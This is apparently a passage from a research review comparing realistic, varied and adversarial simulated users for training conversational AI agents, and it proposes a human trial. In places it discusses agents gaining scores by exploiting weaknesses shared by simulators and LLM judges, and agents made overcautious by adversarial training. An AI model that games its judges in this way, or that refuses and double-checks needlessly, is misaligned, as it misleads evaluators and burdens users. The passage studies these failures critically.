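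Simulators can share a weakness because they run on the same base model, were trained on the same data, or have the whole scenario in their prompts. An agent that opens every conversation by asking for the customer's fallback might succeed with any LLM simulator whose prompt includes it. The same problem arises if one judge scores both training and testing.

The results from Berkeley show how much this can matter. The assistant trained on plain role-play gained 11.9 points with the unseen fine-tuned user, yet people didn't prefer it to the untrained assistant. The unseen user seems to have run on the same base model as the training users, and the judges seem to have been the ones that supplied the training reward. Part of the gain may therefore have been skill at pleasing those judges. (The human trial also covered only writing, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

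Suh and colleagues propose testing across simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user did better than the others in both kinds of test, so their data support using this method to rank trained assistants, but not to decide whether training helped at all.

LLM judges can also share a bias across model families. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with real customers and found that GPT-5.1, as a judge, overestimated how human the agent seemed to participants by 55% of the rating scale and the overall quality of the conversation by 18%. Changing the test user but keeping such a judge would leave the bias in place.

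### When the test user also supplied the training data

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, from Fudan University, shows a larger failure of prompted users. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on two tasks, helping a user revise a document and guiding a student through a math problem. They scored the documents with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference version, and the math by whether the final answer was correct. Each test used 200 cases and three runs.

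| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed conversation logs | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a prompted user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with a fine-tuned user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In document editing, the agent trained with the prompted user did worse than the untrained agent, and its conversations grew from 2,500 tokens to about 4,000. The agent trained with the fine-tuned user did better than the untrained one and used slightly fewer tokens. In mathematics, the difference between the last two rows is within the variation between runs.

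According to the paper's appendix, Qwen3-235B played the user both in the conversations used to train the fine-tuned user and in the final tests. It also graded the mathematics answers in training and testing. The fine-tuned user, which the paper presents as calibrated to human behaviour, had therefore learned to imitate the test user, and the tests would not reveal a flaw in how Qwen3-235B simulates people.

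The experiment is still informative if we treat Qwen3-235B as the population the agent has to serve. It then shows that imitating the eventual users can turn a 6.1-point loss in editing into a 2.4-point gain. Whether imitating people works as well depends on having enough conversations with them, since people are harder to imitate than another language model.

The paper also proves a bound on how far simulated and real performance can differ for a fixed agent:

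|V(π, real users) − V(π, simulator)| ≤ R · Σᵢ (H − i) · δᵢ

H is the number of turns (numbered from 0), R is the largest reward at any turn, and δᵢ is the average distance between the real and simulated replies at turn i. An error in the first turn counts H times because it can affect every later reward. If the error is the same at every turn, the bound grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

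In the paper's experiments, however, the agent receives a reward only at the end. An error can then affect only that one reward, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of turns. To use either version of the bound, a developer has to measure δᵢ in conversations between real users and the trained agent, which requires the human trial that the simulator was supposed to replace.

### Nine unfamiliar simulated users

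*MIMESIS* provides the broadest held-out test. Its researchers, most of them at Meta, trained two agents on the same collection of interactive tasks, one with their frozen 9-billion-parameter simulated user and the other with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight task environments, three of which neither agent had trained in, and with nine other simulated users. Five of these users were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were built to simulate people.

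The agent trained with *MIMESIS* outscored the GPT-5.5-trained agent with all nine models, averaging 29.54 against 26.10. The gain ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 4.25 points with GPT-5.6, the model most similar to GPT-5.5, so any habits the GPT-5.5-trained agent may have learned that work particularly on OpenAI's models were not enough to close the gap.

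Agreement across nine simulated users is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be. The nine scores for each training method seem to come from a single trained agent, so chance in its training run could affect all of them. The tasks and scoring rules also stayed the same throughout. No people talked to the trained agents in the reported experiments.

It is also unclear which property of the simulated user produced the gain. Besides learning from human conversations, *MIMESIS* was rewarded for displaying 13 patterns found in real conversations, including hiding the standards by which the user will judge the answer, gradually changing the request, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. These patterns make the user both more realistic and more difficult. Training another agent with the same simulator, but with the simulator trained without this reward,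 would show how much the patterns contributed.

A further experiment also used the private thought that *MIMESIS* writes before each reply, which gives its reaction to what the agent has just said. A coaching model turned the thought and the reply into a short note on how the agent could have done better. Training then gave more weight to the words in the agent's original response that became more probable once the agent had seen the note. The agent sees no notes after training. This training raised the average to 31.09, again with gains for all nine users.

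The held-out scores suggest that learning from a simulated user's private thoughts did not make the agent more dependent on that user, at least among simulated users. It could easily have done so, because the simulator invents those thoughts.

### Does a higher realism score mean a better training partner?

If realism helps, a developer needs a way to choose a realistic simulator before training. Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which averages six components. Four compare behaviour: communication style and how the user gives information, asks for clarification, and reacts to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the conversation.

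For each behaviour, let M be the simulator's rate and H the human rate. The score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

People write short turns 29% of the time, so a simulator that writes them 1% of the time scores 6.7 on that behaviour. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

UserLM-8B, which was trained on the human side of WildChat, scored 62.0 on the index, below a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 69.5. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulated user the same way, and it was the best training partner in their trial. A developer who chose by the index would have picked a prompted simulator, the kind that did worse in that trial.

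The two results may conflict because they come from different tasks. People on WildChat bring their own questions to a chatbot, while participants in τ-bench play customers with assigned instructions. Some components of the index also matter more for training than others. UserLM-8B did badly on style (30.8) and on how it gives information (50.8), but scored 80.0 for its reactions to errors, ahead of GPT-4o at 72.4. An agent can gain much more by exploiting a simulator that overlooks mistakes than one that punctuates unnaturally. Meshi and colleagues found in clothes shopping that a simulated user can react roughly as people do and still be easy to recognise from its wording.

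Matching people's success rates isn't enough either. Among the simulators in the main results, GPT-4o came closest to people on this measure. Its average error across levels of task difficulty was 9.6 percentage points, compared with a difference of 8.1 between two groups of people, but its style score was 31.5. The comparison also used one fixed agent, whereas a loophole appears when training changes the agent. A simulator could give the right success rate for the current agent but far too high a rate for the agent after training.

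*MIMESIS* reports a larger gap for a newer agent, GPT-5.5. The agent's reported success rate on τ-bench is 63.6% with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% with simulated ones, depending on which of three leading models simulates the user. But Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If both papers use the same human conversations, some of the gap comes from comparing two different agents.

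### A user that adapts without being an opponent

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EAU*, change the simulated user during training, but not to make the agent fail. A coding assistant, Claude Code, reads the training logs at regular intervals and decides what to change. It can rewrite the user's rules or persona, correct a faulty scoring program, add rewards for partial progress, or adjust the learning algorithm's settings. It may make the user harder in order to expose a weakness, or make the task easier when the agent rarely succeeds.

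With probability ε, the simulated user's reply comes from explicit rules, which control exactly what the user reveals and when. Otherwise, an LLM writes the reply. Claude Code can change both the rules and ε during training.

The agents trained with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the default LLM user and were tested with GPT-4o-mini in that role. On ColBench, where the agent has to discover what the user wants through conversation, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 60.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 43.9% for the best earlier method. The gain on τ²-bench was smaller. The average there was 21.5%, compared with 18.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and an earlier method did better on the retail tasks.

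Little of this gain can come from simply mixing rules with an LLM. With a fixed half-and-half mixture and no coding assistant, success on ColBench was 21.3%, which is within the noise of the 20.0% for the LLM alone. A coding assistant with neither the rule-based user nor the instructions for changing a run in progress reached 20.7%. The gain must come from the adaptation, the other changes to training, or both, and the experiments don't show how much the simulated user contributed.

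Cai and colleagues also allowed up to five training runs in sequence, with lessons from each passed to the next, and didn't equalise total computation across methods. They warn that results with simulated users aren't evidence of reliable behaviour with real ones.

### Realism, variety and opposition compared

Of the three, realism has the strongest support, because only realism has a human trial that changed the simulated user and kept everything else fixed. But the evidence comes from one small assistant and three kinds of writing task. Other ways of building a realistic user, such as Zhu and colleagues' discriminator training, might work better or worse than simple fine-tuning.

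Varying the simulated users has had mixed results. A more random customer made LOGIGEN's agent hold up better when a different model played the customer, and personas worked better than plain role-play at Berkeley. But a sales agent that practised with three fixed LLM customers did much worse than one that practised with a single well-chosen customer.

Most of the evidence for training against adversarial users comes from simulation. The MASP agent that Liu and colleagues trained did well with users other than the one it trained against, but those users were language models and the agent had a scaffold to guide it.

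No human trial appears to have isolated the effect of training against an adversarial simulated user. The closest is GAIA's small bargaining trial, but its agents differed in much more than whether their training partners were opponents, so it can't isolate that effect either.

### What does the agent lose with ordinary users?

An agent trained to handle the most difficult users could become tiresome for everyone else. No one seems to have measured this in adversarially trained agents with real people, and the evidence from simulations is indirect.

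One encouraging result from Berkeley is that training with a harder simulated user did not make an assistant worse with an easier one. The untrained assistant scored 60.9 with a fine-tuned simulated user and 68.5 with one based on plain role-play, so the fine-tuned user was harder to serve. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the role-play user, about the same as the assistant trained with the role-play user (88.5).

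An adversarial simulated user may differ from real people, who may seldom be difficult in the way that hurts the agent most. Success rates alone would not show whether training against such a user has made the agent too cautious. A customer who gets the right flight after four needless questions counts as a success, so a test should also record the number of turns, the time taken, and how often the agent refuses or double-checks something that was fine.

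### A trial that would compare all three

A proper comparison would train four agents from the same base model, on the same tasks and with the same reward:

1. The nominal agent practises with a prompted LLM.
2. The realistic agent practises with a model fine-tuned on human conversations.
3. The varied agent practises with many personas played by several different LLMs.
4. The adversarial agent practises with an opponent that starts as the fine-tuned model and can depart from it only within a set limit.

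Starting the opponent from the fine-tuned model ensures that opposition alone explains the difference between the second and fourth agents. If the opponent started from a prompted LLM, the agent trained against it could do worse because its partner was less realistic.

A comparison at equal computation has to count the computation used to train the opponent. If the two models take turns training and each phase needs fresh conversations, the adversarial agent learns from 32,000 of 64,000 conversations, while the other agents learn from all 64,000. The researchers should also train each agent several times from different random seeds, since MASP's results and several others come from single runs.

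Each person would then talk to one agent for a whole conversation, without knowing which one it was. If the tasks had outcomes that could be checked, such as bookings, the researchers wouldn't have to rely on an LLM judge, and participants could rate the conversation separately. The researchers should also run every agent with its own training simulator to measure the agent's excess. If the argument for adversarial users is right, the excess will be smallest for the fourth agent.

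If the nominal agent succeeds 63.6% of the time, such a trial would need about 1,400 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four agents would take about 5,600 conversations, over eleven times as many as the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected. Detecting a 10-point improvement would take only about 340 per agent.

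Researchers would also need to compare results for the hardest customers, not just averages, because adversarial training is supposed to help most with those customers. They could identify the hardest tenth by having each participant first talk briefly with a separate reference agent. With 1,400 participants per agent, that group would include 140 people for each agent, enough to detect a difference of about 17 points. If the adversarial agent did no better than the realistic one even with this group, there would be little reason to train an opponent for it.
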